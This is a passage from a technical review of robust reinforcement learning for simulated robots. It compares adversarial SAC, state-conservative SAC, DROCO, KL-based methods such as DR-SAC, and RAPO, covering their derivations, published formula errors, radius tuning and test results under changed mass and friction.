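Stanton and colleagues repeated the experiments with radii from about 0.0003 (e⁻⁸) to 1 (e⁰). At the largest radius, the adversary could move a state variable by a full standard deviation at every step. They plotted the relative AUC for each robot, separately for mass and friction.

A radius of e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, worked well on the Hopper, Walker and Ant. The gains were moderate, as none of the plots extends to a relative AUC of 1.5. All of them extend down to about 0.5 or lower, so a badly chosen radius can hurt performance more than a good one improves it. As the radius approaches zero, the algorithm becomes plain SAC. When the radius is very large, every action seems to lead to a bad state, and the critic's estimates no longer separate good actions from bad ones.

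HalfCheetah and the Humanoid did not become more robust at a radius of e⁻⁵, and a smaller radius doesn't appear to make them more robust either. Stanton and colleagues say that reducing the radius until nominal performance no longer suffers produces policies similar to plain SAC's on these two robots.

### Why random noise did less

The linear adversary gave the most consistent improvement across the robots and tests, ahead of both random noise and a gradient-based adversary.

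Noise performed worse than the adversary, but not because it was too small. Its best standard deviation was about e⁻⁵, the same as the adversary's radius, and it disturbed every state variable independently. For the Ant's 27 variables, a typical noise displacement has a length of √27 × 0.0067 = 0.035, about five times the adversary's radius, unless the code also shortened the noise to fit the ball.

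The likely reason is that noise moves the state in random directions. If the value of a state falls by 100 for each unit of displacement in some direction, an adversary that moves the state by 0.0067 in that direction lowers the value by 0.67. Noise raises the value about as often as it lowers it, so the average target hardly changes unless the value function is strongly curved.

Noise also accumulates more slowly. Over 100 steps, independent random displacements typically add up to 0.067 standard deviations in any one variable, a tenth of what the adversary can achieve by always pushing the same way. A heavier body or a smoother floor disturbs the robot consistently throughout the episode, which is more like the adversary's effect than like noise. This is inferred from the algorithm. Stanton and colleagues did not test it.

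### Why the gradient did worse

More surprisingly, a linear adversary, which uses the same weights everywhere, produced more robust policies than a gradient-based one. The gradient-based adversary computes the gradient of the critic's estimate afresh for every transition and moves the next state directly against it, which lowers the estimate most when the radius is small. This makes it the stronger adversary, measured by the critic's estimate. Training against such gradient-based attacks is also a standard defence in image classification.

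Stanton and colleagues conjecture that the critic is the cause. It is a very biased estimate of the true return, so its gradient may point towards states where the estimate is unreliable instead of states that are actually bad for the robot. An image classifier has less of this problem because the correct label is known and the loss can be computed exactly.

An error in the critic can make the gradient adversary much weaker. Suppose the true value rises by 10 per unit of a robot's speed and doesn't depend on its knee angle, but the critic has wrongly learned that the value also rises by 40 per unit of the angle. The critic's gradient is (10, 40), so a gradient adversary with radius ε mostly changes the knee angle. The critic's estimate falls by 41ε, but the true value falls by only 2.4ε. An adversary that reduced only the speed would lower the true value by 10ε.

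The linear adversary learns from the same critic, but it may be misled less because it has to use the same weights for every state. If the critic's errors point in different directions in different states, they partly cancel when the adversary learns its weights, while a real weakness that many states share does not. An error that was the same in every state would mislead both adversaries.

Another possible explanation is that the linear adversary's displacements are more realistic, because a linear function of the state and action resembles some real changes in physics, such as a change in the braking cart's mass. Training with this adversary may then help regardless of the critic's quality.

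The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. One could test them by applying each adversary's displacements to the robot in the simulator and measuring the actual loss of return. If the critic's bias is the cause, the gradient adversary should lower the critic's estimate a lot but the real return only a little. Stanton and colleagues suggest regularizing the critic or using a larger group of critics to make it harder to exploit, but they did not try either. Their finding may not hold for other algorithms, since Kuang and colleagues obtained robust policies with a method based on the critic's gradient.

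### Choosing the radius without knowing what will change

Adversarial SAC is meant for changes that nobody can specify or simulate during training. Yet Stanton and colleagues measured the effect of the radius with the same mass and friction tests they used to evaluate the method. They don't say which score they used for tuning, but e⁻⁵ is the radius that did well in those tests. Anyone who chooses a radius this way needs a simulator that can vary mass and friction, and could also use it for domain randomization.

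Part of the concern is that the best radius may have scored highest by luck. Suppose the adversary has no effect, and the relative AUC is measured at five radii with a random error of 0.1. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.12 on average, which looks like a 12 per cent improvement. Luck matters less when one radius is chosen for all five robots and both kinds of change, because each radius is then judged by its average over ten scores. If the errors in those scores are independent, the best average will be only about 1.04. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain consistent gains on three robots.

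The more serious concern is that tuning the radius on the test changes uses knowledge of how large those changes will be. A radius that gives the best results when mass doubles might be too small for a bigger change, or make the policy needlessly cautious for a smaller one. Tuning this way fits the amount of caution to the test changes, even if the policy never trained with them.

However, the same radius worked for both mass and friction on three quite different robots. If each kind of change had needed its own radius, the method would have been unlikely to work for a third kind. A stronger test would be to choose the radius using mass alone and report results only for friction, or to choose it on one robot and test it on others. Liu and colleagues came closer to the second design with A2P-SAC. They tuned the adversary's initial strength on the Hopper, then used the same value, 0.1, on all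 their robots.

The rule that Stanton and colleagues suggest uses only the nominal return, so it doesn't need an altered simulator. They say it would keep the benefits on the Hopper, Walker and Ant, but they don't report which radius it would select for each robot or how the resulting policies would score. The rule also depends on what counts as a noticeable drop in the nominal return. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 500, the difference between two averages of ten seeds has a standard error of about 220, so a real loss of 300 could easily go unnoticed.

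Even when people can't predict what will change, they may be able to estimate how much. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), which trains policies to time the treatment of simulated patients, recommends matching the training radius to the size of the changes expected in deployment, though the match may not need to be exact. When the patients' dynamics could shift by up to a radius of 1, a policy trained with a radius of 0.5 kept the disease from progressing for 25.1 months on average, compared with 17.5 months for a policy trained without robustness. But the radius there limits changes in a model of the disease, so a value that works well there can't be used to choose the radius for a robot's state.

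### Comparisons that are still missing

The main text of the 2021 paper is only four pages long, and there appears to be no extended version or independent replication. All its tests are in simulation, so they leave out the noisy sensors, delays and worn parts of a real robot. The tests also change mass and friction separately. Good results on each don't guarantee good results when both change at once, because a heavier robot on a smoother floor needs more force to accelerate and has less grip per unit of weight.

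*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* warns that comparing single scores can hide overfitting or dependence on the experimental setup. Independent tests with other robots and other kinds of change would help rule out both problems for adversarial SAC.

The paper compares adversarial SAC only with plain SAC and with variants of its own displacement, not with domain randomization, RARL or RAP. The experiments therefore show that the adversary can improve SAC, but not that it works better than those three methods.

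Later benchmarks by Zouitine and colleagues and in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* cite the adversarial soft actor-critic paper but don't test its method. Both group it with methods that defend against false observations and don't aim to withstand changed dynamics. This classification is inconsistent with the paper's published losses, which model a change in dynamics.

The library of Chen and colleagues contains 17 robust methods, but not adversarial SAC. A direct comparison would be useful, because in the library's Hopper tests, SAC with domain randomization did best of the online methods both when the dynamics changed and when actions were delayed. Its training varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength, each by at most 10 per cent. The changes in dynamics included pushes of 60 newtons and motors weakened by 20 per cent, so varying a few properties over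 narrow ranges gave some protection against changes not seen in training. Part of the lead may come from SAC itself, because most of the competing methods used PPO.

Chen and colleagues also found that methods did not reliably perform best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for. Adversarial SAC was designed for unspecified changes in dynamics, but its published tests cover only two such changes. An engineer can't tell from these tests whether it would protect a robot better than randomizing a few parameters by 10 per cent.

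## Replacing the adversary with a gradient penalty

If an adversary can displace the next state only slightly, the critic's gradient gives the worst direction and a short formula gives the loss of value, so the adversary doesn't have to be a separate learned function. In December 2021, Kuang and colleagues used this formula in state-conservative SAC, which replaces the adversary with a penalty subtracted from the critic's estimates. They derived the method from a set of possible dynamics.

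### Distance as the cost of moving probability

The set is defined by Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another. Moving probability q over a distance d costs q × d. Shifting a whole distribution by 0.01 therefore costs 0.01, and so does moving one per cent of it by 1. Let s̃ be a next state under the nominal dynamics p₀ and s′ the place to which a plan moves it. Then

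W(p,p₀) = min over plans that turn p₀ into p of E[d(s′,s̃)]

where d is a distance between states. Higher-order versions average a power of d and then take the corresponding root.

The Wasserstein distance suits MuJoCo's deterministic physics. If extra mass shifts the Hopper's next state by 0.01, the distance is 0.01, whereas the divergence in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem would be infinite. The uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a distance ε of the nominal dynamics at every state and action. It is therefore rectangular, so the one-step robust Bellman equation applies.

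### From the worst dynamics to the worst next state

Let V(s) be the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions in state s. The robust target requires the lowest possible E[V(s′)] when the average distance E[d(s′,s̃)] is at most ε. Searching through all probability distributions is impractical, but one can put a price λ on distance instead:

max over λ ≥ 0 of E[min over s′ of (V(s′) + λ(d(s′,s̃) − ε))]

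For a given penalty for moving states, the adversary can choose where to move each nominal next state separately, so the search over distributions becomes a search over states.

Kuang and colleagues then replace the average over next states with the single next state stored in the transition. If V and the distance are convex, the expression becomes

min of V(s′) over all s′ with d(s′,s̃) ≤ ε

Applying the discount and adding the reward gives r + γ min V(s′), the same target that adversarial SAC approximates with its linear adversary.

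Convexity matters because it prevents the adversary from gaining anything by randomizing the next state. When V is convex, its value at the average of several states is never higher than the average of its values at those states. Without convexity, randomizing can help the adversary. Suppose the nominal next state is 0, and V is 250 below 1 but zero from 1 upwards, because the robot falls there. With ε = 0.01, displacing the state by at most 0.01 leaves V at 250. But the Wasserstein set also contains dynamics that keep the state at 0 with probability 0.99 and send it to 1 with probability 0.01, which lowers the expected value to 247.5. The value function of a robot that can fall has steep drops and is not convex. Kuang and colleagues say that convexity can hold over a finite horizon when rewards, dynamics and policy are all linear and deterministic, which excludes walking robots.

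A simpler way to rule out gambles is to allow only deterministic dynamics in the set. The Wasserstein distance is then the ordinary distance between two next states, and for any V, the worst dynamics correspond to the worst next state. The restriction is reasonable for changes in mass and friction in MuJoCo, because the altered physics is also deterministic.

If the nominal dynamics are random, the two problems can differ even when V is convex. Suppose the robot is equally likely to reach either of two states. Near one of them, V can fall by 10 per unit of distance, and near the other it is flat. If each state can move by at most ε, the average value can fall by at most 5ε. The Wasserstein adversary only has to keep the average displacement within ε, so it can move the steep state by 2ε and leave the other in place, which lowers the average value by 10ε. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge in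 an appendix that the equivalence need not hold for random dynamics.

### Deriving the penalty

Finding the worst next state for every transition would still require many gradient steps. State-conservative SAC avoids them by treating V as linear within a small region:

V(s + δ) ≈ V(s) + Σ (∂V/∂sᵢ) δᵢ

The region is a box, in which each state variable can move by up to ε independently of the others. The worst displacement moves every variable by the full ε, downwards where the derivative is positive and upwards where it is negative. The value then falls by

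ε Σ |∂V/∂sᵢ| = ε‖∇V‖₁

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. If the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 0.005, the worst displacement is (−0.005, 0.005), and the penalty is 0.005 × (3 + 4) = 0.035.

Kuang and colleagues checked the approximation by plotting a trained SAC critic in two directions around a randomly chosen state, and found it close to linear. They normalised the states, so an ε of 0.005 is half a per cent of each variable's standard deviation. Linearity is plausible in most states over so short a distance, but the plots don't show whether it holds where the robot is about to fall.

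### Where the penalty enters

The critic's target becomes

y = r + γ(Q̄(s′,a′) − ε‖∇Q̄(s′,a′)‖₁ − α log π(a′|s′))

where Q̄ is the smaller of the two target networks' estimates and the gradient is taken with respect to the state. The policy's action depends on the state, so the gradient includes the effect of a displacement on the action as well. In the earlier Hopper example, a penalty of 0.035 lowers the target from 250.5 to 250.465. The reduction is small, but it recurs at every step, and with γ = 0.99 a constant penalty of 0.035 eventually lowers the estimate by about 3.5.

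The policy has a penalty of its own:

L(π) = E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) + ε‖∇Q(s,a)‖₁]

In adversarial SAC, the adversary influences the policy only through the critic. Here, the policy loss also directly penalizes actions whose value would drop if the current state shifted slightly.

The published versions of these two formulas omit the L1 norm that the derivation calls for, so as printed they subtract a vector from a scalar. They also use the gradient for a sampled action, whereas the derivation uses the gradient of the average over actions. If the derivative is 3 for half of the actions and −3 for the rest, the average gradient is zero, but the average of the norms is 3. If the code takes the norm separately for each sample, it therefore penalises some states more than the derivation requires.

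Training needs no altered simulator or second agent, but computing the gradients adds about 32 per cent to the training time, averaged over four tasks. On one graphics card, 1,000 steps of Hopper training took 22.8 seconds, compared with 17.3 for plain SAC.

The penalty does not make the braking cart's policy gentler. With a reward of −v² and no limit on the force, the value is highest and its gradient is zero when the cart is at rest, so the best policy still stops the cart in one step.

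### Results with changed mass and friction

Kuang and colleagues trained policies on the Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and inverted double pendulum tasks, with five seeds each. They chose ε = 0.005 by a grid search on the Hopper and used it for all four tasks. Each point in their robustness plots averages 160 episodes, eight from each of four late versions of the policy in each of five training runs. That is enough episodes to measure each policy precisely, but there are only five independent runs from which to estimate how much the results depend on the seed.

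State-conservative SAC tolerated changes in mass and friction better than plain SAC, with almost the same return under nominal physics. In a further test, the researchers varied mass and friction at the same time, drawing each at random from a bell curve around its nominal value. For the Hopper, mass ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times nominal and friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times. Over 100,000 evaluations per task, the returns of state-conservative SAC were more concentrated at high values than those of plain SAC on the Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result differs from that of adversarial SAC, which did not make that robot more robust. On the double pendulum, state-conservative and plain SAC did about equally well, because only extreme changes impaired either one.

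State-conservative SAC also had higher average returns on most tasks than a SAC version of action-robust training, in which an adversary's action replaced the policy's with probability 0.1. The action-robust policies lost performance under nominal physics on several tasks. But the comparison may favour the penalty, since Kuang and colleagues tuned ε on the Hopper and took the adversary's settings from the original action-robust work, which used DDPG.

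The researchers also had to change how the adversary learned, because an adversary that minimises SAC's usual objective, return plus entropy, can lower it without limit by making its own actions less and less random. They trained the adversary in the style of TD3 instead, without an entropy term.

An ablation tested the penalty in the critic's update alone and in the policy's update alone. Both uses contributed to robustness. A further test compared five values of ε. Results changed little between 0.001 and 0.005, but at 0.01 and above, policies performed worse even under nominal physics.

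Doubling ε may do so much harm because the penalty accumulates over time. Kuang and colleagues suggest starting the search for ε at a value where the penalty is about 0.5 per cent of the original objective. If the penalty took 0.5 per cent off the value of every state, the critic would behave as though γ were about 0.985 instead of 0.99. A steady reward of 3 per step would then be worth about 200 instead of 300. Doubling the penalty would reduce this to about 150.

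### Why gradients helped here and not there

Stanton and colleagues found that an adversary based on the critic's gradient produced less robust policies than a linear one, and suspected that the gradient exploited errors in the critic. Kuang and colleagues' state-conservative SAC uses the same kind of gradient, and it improved robustness. The two findings are compatible because Kuang and colleagues never tested a linear adversary, so the gradient could be better than no adversary and still worse than a linear one. The methods also differ in several ways that could affect how useful the gradient is.

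| | Gradient adversary of Stanton and colleagues | State-conservative SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the displacement | Total length of 0.0067 | 0.005 for each variable |
| Updates affected | Critic | Critic and policy |
| Entropy coefficient | Fixed at 0.2 | Adjusted automatically |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Batch size | 100 | 256 |
| Training steps | 3 million | 1 million (200,000 for the double pendulum) |
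| State normalisation | Updated during training | Fixed, from an earlier SAC run |

The limit on the displacement may be the most important difference. In the earlier example, a faulty critic had a gradient of (10, 40) for speed and knee angle, although only speed mattered. An adversary with a limit on total length lowered the true value by only 2.4ε. In a box, each variable has its own limit, so the speed moves by the full ε however far the knee angle moves, and the true value falls by 10ε. The critic's error still inflates the penalty to 50ε, though. The box also allows larger displacements overall. For the Hopper's eleven variables, its corners are 0.0166 from the centre, about 2.5 times the radius that Stanton and colleagues used.

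The penalty in the policy loss could also matter, since removing it made state-conservative SAC less robust. The gradient adversary changed only the critic's targets, so it lacked this penalty.

A third possible cause is that the methods compute the gradient at different states. In Stanton and colleagues' printed formula, the gradient adversary uses the gradient at the current state and action but applies the displacement to the next state. State-conservative SAC computes the gradient for its target at the next state. Consecutive states are usually close, but the value can change abruptly when a foot lands or slips. If the code followed the printed formula, the adversary may sometimes have moved the next state in the wrong direction.

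The training settings might also have made one critic's gradient more reliable than the other's. For instance, larger learning steps and smaller batches tend to make a network's estimates noisier. But neither paper measured how accurate its critic's gradient was.

No published experiment appears to compare the two methods directly, and neither paper cites the other. Liu and colleagues later tested their A2P-SAC on changed mass and friction, but compared it only with plain SAC and an action-robust SAC with a fixed adversary strength. A useful experiment would first compare the gradient and linear adversaries in the same code, then switch the gradient adversary from a ball to a box, and finally add the policy penalty. If the box alone removed the linear adversary's advantage, that advantage would likely be due to how the budget was divided.

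### Worst predictions from stored data

State-conservative SAC collects its own experience in a simulator. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a worst next state to training from stored data alone. Its algorithm, DROCO, learns from a small "target" dataset, recorded on the robot that will be deployed, and a large "source" dataset from a robot or simulator with different physics. It has to cope with both the mismatch between the two datasets and changes after deployment.

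A small target dataset makes the second problem worse. Qiao and colleagues trained Hopper policies with IGDF, an earlier method that selects the source data most similar to the target data. After a mild change in body shape, the score fell by 21.8 per cent for a policy trained with the full target dataset and by 66.9 per cent for one trained with a tenth of it.

For target data, DROCO uses the ordinary one-step target. For source data, it needs the worst next state near the recorded one, but it finds this state without a gradient or a fixed radius. It first trains seven models of the dynamics on the target data. For each source transition, every model predicts where the target robot would have ended up, and DROCO computes

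penalty = V(s′) − lowest V among the predicted states

target = r + γ(V(s′) − β × penalty)

Suppose the recorded next state is worth 250 and the lowest-valued prediction is worth 243. With β = 1, the target uses 243, and with β = 0.5 it uses 246.5. Values of β up to 1 worked best on most tasks, which suggests that the full worst case was often too pessimistic. For source data, DROCO also replaces the squared-error loss with one that grows linearly for large errors, so a few badly wrong targets have less influence.

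The spread of the predictions replaces ε. It tends to be wide where target data are scarce, which helps against errors caused by a small dataset. It is less informative about later wear or damage. With plenty of data from an undamaged robot, all seven models could make similar predictions and still be wrong once a joint stiffens.

Qiao and colleagues use the reduction from dynamics to states to prove a lower bound on the policy's value after deployment. They state the reduction for random dynamics in general, but the example with one steep and one flat state contradicts this. Their proof uses one multiplier λ for the whole distribution, but limiting each next state separately requires a multiplier for each. The reduction holds if all the dynamics are deterministic, as in their MuJoCo tests. The bound also requires that the region around each recorded source state contain every next state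 the target robot could reach. The seven predictions do not guarantee this, as the researchers acknowledge.

They tested the finished policies under three kinds of change. Kinematic changes restrict how far some joints can rotate, and body-shape changes resize parts such as the thighs or torso. Worst-value changes move each next state to the point within a given distance where the critic's estimate is lowest. The table shows how much the score on HalfCheetah dropped relative to the unchanged robot. OTDF is another method that selects source data similar to the target data.

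| Change at deployment | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joints, mildest level | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Altered body shape, mildest level | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Worst-value displacement, largest scale | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

OTDF scored highest on the unchanged robot, with 79.6 against 67.4 for DROCO and 47.6 for IGDF, where 100 is an expert's score. After the mildest change in body shape, these percentages leave DROCO at about 39 and OTDF at about 30, so DROCO's advantage does not come only from its lower starting score. But OTDF and IGDF were designed only for the mismatch between datasets. Qiao and colleagues also chose some of DROCO's settings separately for each dataset. They cite state-conservative SAC but do not test its penalty.

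The joint test was also not entirely unforeseen, because the source data came from a HalfCheetah with a restricted joint. Qiao and colleagues say this is why DROCO lost more when the body shape changed, which the data did not include. They did not test changes in mass or friction.

The worst-value test is somewhat relevant to the dispute over gradients because it moves the robot itself into a state that the critic rates as bad. IGDF and OTDF lost most of their scores, so the states that their critics rated lowest were often bad in reality. However, the largest scale was 0.2, far beyond the radii that Kuang and colleagues or Stanton and colleagues used in training, and random displacements of that size might have lowered the scores nearly as much.

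## Guarding against the worst dynamics within a statistical distance

Adversarial SAC and state-conservative SAC prepare a policy for next states slightly displaced from the nominal one. Other methods keep the same possible next states but make the bad ones more likely. They limit this change using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This limit gives a simple formula for the worst case, but the formula has no effect when the physics is deterministic, as in MuJoCo. How well these methods work therefore depends on where they get their randomness.

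### Making bad outcomes more likely

For nominal dynamics p₀ and changed dynamics p, the divergence at one state and action is

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p₀(s′))

where the sum runs over the possible next states. It is zero when p and p₀ are the same, and it grows as p gives more probability to next states that are rare under p₀. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it does not depend on how far apart the states are. The uncertainty set contains all dynamics whose divergence is at most a budget ε at every state and action, so it is rectangular.

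Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The average is 9.0. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome to about 0.257, because

0.257 × log(0.257/0.1) + 0.743 × log(0.743/0.9) ≈ 0.1

The worst average is then about 7.4.

With many possible next states, one can put a price β on divergence and minimise E[V(s′)] + β(KL(p‖p₀) − ε), where V is the value of a state. The solution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting it back gives the dual formula:

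worst average = max over β ≥ 0 of (−β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βε)

The expectation uses only the nominal dynamics, so a search over all distributions in the set becomes a search for one number. This number, β, is also called a temperature, but it is separate from SAC's entropy coefficient α. In the example, the formula gives these values:

| Temperature β | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.29 |
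| 5 | 7.03 |
| 8.8 | 7.43 |
| 20 | 6.74 |

The best temperature is about 8.8. It multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by exp(10/8.8), or about 3.1, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.257. Every other temperature gives a lower value, so an imprecise search can only make the critic's target too pessimistic, provided the expectation is exact. Small errors in the temperature have little effect, and at β = 8 the formula still gives 7.42.

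### Nothing to reweight in a deterministic simulator

The adversary can never send the robot to a next state that has zero probability under the nominal dynamics, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this fact in a proof, where a state that always leads back to itself under the nominal dynamics also does so under all dynamics within a finite KL budget.

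MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the KL divergence of a heavier Hopper from the nominal one is infinite, like the divergence in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, and the change lies outside the uncertainty set. If the nominal next state is certain and has a value of 250, the dual formula becomes 250 − βε, which reaches its maximum of 250 at β = 0. A KL-robust critic trained on deterministic physics is therefore the same as an ordinary critic, however large the budget ε.

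Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, compare four ways of limiting the change in dynamics. KL and the Pearson chi-square divergence rule out next states that the original dynamics never produce, while Wasserstein distance and total variation allow them. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.01, the adversary can send the robot to the worst possible state, such as a fall, one per cent of the time. But it can't shift a deterministic next state slightly on every step, because that would move all of the probability. Of the four, only the Wasserstein distance stays small when every next state shifts slightly.

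Noise makes the KL divergence finite. If the next state follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the changed physics moves its centre by d, then

KL = d²/(2σ²)

A budget of 0.1 covers shifts of up to 0.45σ. The size of the noise therefore matters as much as the budget, and halving σ quadruples the budget needed to cover the same shift.

### Adding the noise by hand

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, added noise to the robot's actions because the KL set would otherwise not be well defined. On the Hopper and Walker, the noise had a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the braking cart had the same noise in its force, a budget of 0.1 would cover masses from only about 0.97 to 1.03 at a force of 1.

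For the Hopper, noise in the actions isn't enough to make the divergence finite. The state has eleven variables, but three noisy torques can spread the next state in only three directions, and a change in mass generally moves it in other directions too.

Herremans and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the divergence between two learned models instead of between two simulators. The first model predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve for each variable. An adversarial model then changes the centre and width of each curve to lower the return, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the first model. SAC trains on transitions generated by the adversarial model. The divergence is always finite because the widths are never zero, but the widths partly reflect what the first model has failed to learn.

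On the Hopper, the adversarial model made sensible changes, increasing the torso's angular velocity, which makes the robot harder to balance, and reducing its forward speed. The policies did better in most cases than those trained without the adversarial model when tested with changed torso mass and friction on the Hopper and Walker, and with changed pendulum mass. Herremans and colleagues used only three training seeds, and they describe their results as often falling between those of non-robust algorithms and RARL. They also set the adversary's strength separately for each robot, with values from 0.001 to 0.3.

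*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) applies the reweighting directly. The algorithm draws several next states, picks one at random, favoring those with low values, and passes it to any ordinary learning method. This requires a simulator that can draw many next states for the same state and action. In a deterministic simulator, all the draws would be identical, so the reweighting would have no effect.

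### The robust critic in DR-SAC

Distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC) learns from a fixed dataset, with no simulator to draw from. Its critic uses the dual formula in place of the ordinary value of the next state:

y = r + γ(−g log(average of exp(−V(s̃)/g)) − gε)

Here V(s̃) includes the entropy bonus, as in plain SAC, and g is the temperature for the current state and action. The average runs over several possible next states s̃.

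The dataset almost never contains two transitions from the same state and action, so each average has only one next state. With one next state, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the target becomes r + γ(V(s′) − gε). The target then gives the critic no information about which outcomes could become more likely. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that turns random numbers into samples resembling its training data. Given a state and action, the VAE generates a set of next states for the average.

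DR-SAC trains one network, g(s,a), to maximise the dual formula on average over the dataset, because finding the best temperature separately for every transition would be slow. The researchers prove that optimising over all such functions gives the same result as solving each case separately. On a pendulum task, training took 4.7 minutes with the network, 260 minutes with separate searches, and 1.7 minutes with plain SAC. The two DR-SAC versions were about equally robust.

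The rest of each update follows SAC. DR-SAC uses two critics on simple tasks and five on HalfCheetah and Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. *DR-SAC* proves that an exact version of the procedure converges to the best robust policy, but only for a finite set of actions.

### Where DR-SAC's randomness comes from

The pendulum, Reacher and HalfCheetah have deterministic physics, so a perfect VAE would generate the same next state every time, and DR-SAC with the best temperature would reduce to SAC. On these tasks, the adversary can therefore only choose among the VAE's errors.

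Huang and colleagues distinguish the error in a learned model from the protection a designer adds by choosing a budget. DR-SAC mixes the two on deterministic physics, since the budget has no effect without the model's error. That error might still be useful. If the VAE is least accurate when a foot lands or slips, its samples may spread out in situations where changed physics has a large effect. But a more accurate model would provide less protection, and *DR-SAC* doesn't report how widely the samples spread.

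The paper's bound on the loss from using a learned model does not resolve this, because it assumes that the model and the true dynamics allow exactly the same next states. For deterministic physics, only a perfect model meets that condition.

On the pendulum, DR-SAC stayed more robust than SAC when the VAE used between 5 and 20 random inputs. When a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, replaced the VAE, robustness was similar but training took at least 4.5 times as long. It would also be useful to train SAC on the plain average of the VAE's samples. If that version were equally robust, the benefit would come from smoothing the targets, not from guarding against the worst case.

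### How DR-SAC performed

For each task, the researchers built a dataset of a million transitions from a trained policy that took random actions 30 or 50 per cent of the time. They tested the finished policies under changed physics, noisy observations or random actions. On a simulated lunar lander with engine power changed by 20 per cent, DR-SAC scored about 240 and every other method below 180. On HalfCheetah, with the damping of the rear joints changed by up to 50 per cent, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300, while SAC fell below 5,950.

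DR-SAC's most prominent result is a score 9.8 times that of SAC when the lander lost 30 per cent of its engine power. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the lander's score can be negative and its zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 196 and 20 have a ratio of 9.8, but adding 100 points to both would reduce it to about 2.5. The 6 per cent lead on HalfCheetah is a better guide to the benefit for a running robot.

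DR-SAC was also much faster than robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), an earlier method that limits total variation instead of KL divergence. On Reacher, training took 32 minutes with DR-SAC, 159 with RFQI and 13 with plain SAC. The comparison of robustness is less fair, because the researchers searched for the DR-SAC budget that gave the most robust policy on each task, then used the same number as RFQI's limit on total variation. Huang and colleagues note that equal limits on different distances do not necessarily allow comparable changes.

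Because of that search, the budgets, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.75, were chosen with knowledge of the tests. The published curves average 50 episodes, but *DR-SAC* doesn't state how many separately trained policies they include. If there was only one per method, part of the difference could be due to the random seed. None of the tests changed the mass or friction of a walking or running robot.

### RAPO's ensemble of simulators

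Robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), which Kim and Sreenath published in April 2026, gets its randomness from a group of simulators with different physical parameters. Each simulator is deterministic, but drawing one at random makes the next state random. The possible next states are therefore those that physical changes, such as a heavier body or a smoother floor, would produce.

RAPO trains its policy with PPO. As in adversarial SAC, the robot moves only in the nominal simulator, and the altered physics affects training through the critic's targets. For each state and action the robot visits, RAPO draws a set of simulators and computes the next state each would have produced. It then applies the dual formula to the values of those states. RAPO calculates displacements from actual changes in mass or friction, rather than choosing them from within a small ball as adversarial SAC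 does. This requires additional simulation at every update.

To avoid a slow search for the best temperature, Kim and Sreenath introduce a small network, AdvNet, that predicts the inverse temperature η = 1/β for each state and action. However, their pseudocode still runs a search after each prediction and uses its result in the target. The detailed pseudocode also leaves out the final term of the dual formula, −ε/η, which the main text includes. In the example with values of 10 and 0, leaving it out would raise the result from 7.43 to 8.31, so the policy would train against a milder worst case.

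RAPO also changes how often it draws each simulator. It gives simulator k a weight proportional to

exp(−c·hₖ)

where hₖ is the average value of the next states that simulator k produces. A second KL budget determines the constant c. Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and have average values of 250, 248 and 240. With a budget of 0.1, c is about 0.1 and the weights become roughly 20, 25 and 55 per cent. EPOpt would discard the easier episodes altogether, while RAPO continues to draw every simulator.

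The ensemble does not fully solve the problem with deterministic physics. Kim and Sreenath say that the dual formula guarantees robustness beyond the simulators in the ensemble, but it can only reweight the next states that those simulators produce. If the ensemble has simulators with masses of 1.0 and 1.2, a robot with a mass of 1.1 generally reaches a state that neither predicts, so the KL divergence of its dynamics from the ensemble's is infinite.

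Even a simulator in the ensemble can lie outside the set. With 16 equally likely simulators that all predict different next states, always using the worst one gives a divergence of log 16, or about 2.8, so a budget of 0.1 excludes it. Adding more simulators increases this divergence. The set contains mixtures that favour difficult physics, but not the dynamics of a robot that stays heavy for the whole episode. Whether training on such mixtures prepares a policy for one fixed mass has to be tested.

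### Tests on walking robots

Kim and Sreenath trained policies for the two-legged Walker2d with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque between 0.8 and 1.2 times their nominal values. They then tested the policies by changing one property at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, and ran five seeds. The comparison methods were PPO, PPO with domain randomization, RARL and EPOpt.

Within the training range, RAPO's returns were close to PPO's. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed and domain randomization only slowed the decline, while RAPO's returns fell modestly. RAPO also did best outside the range on the Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, although its lead on the Ant was smaller. The methods had the same amount of experience in the nominal simulator, but RAPO used more computation per step.

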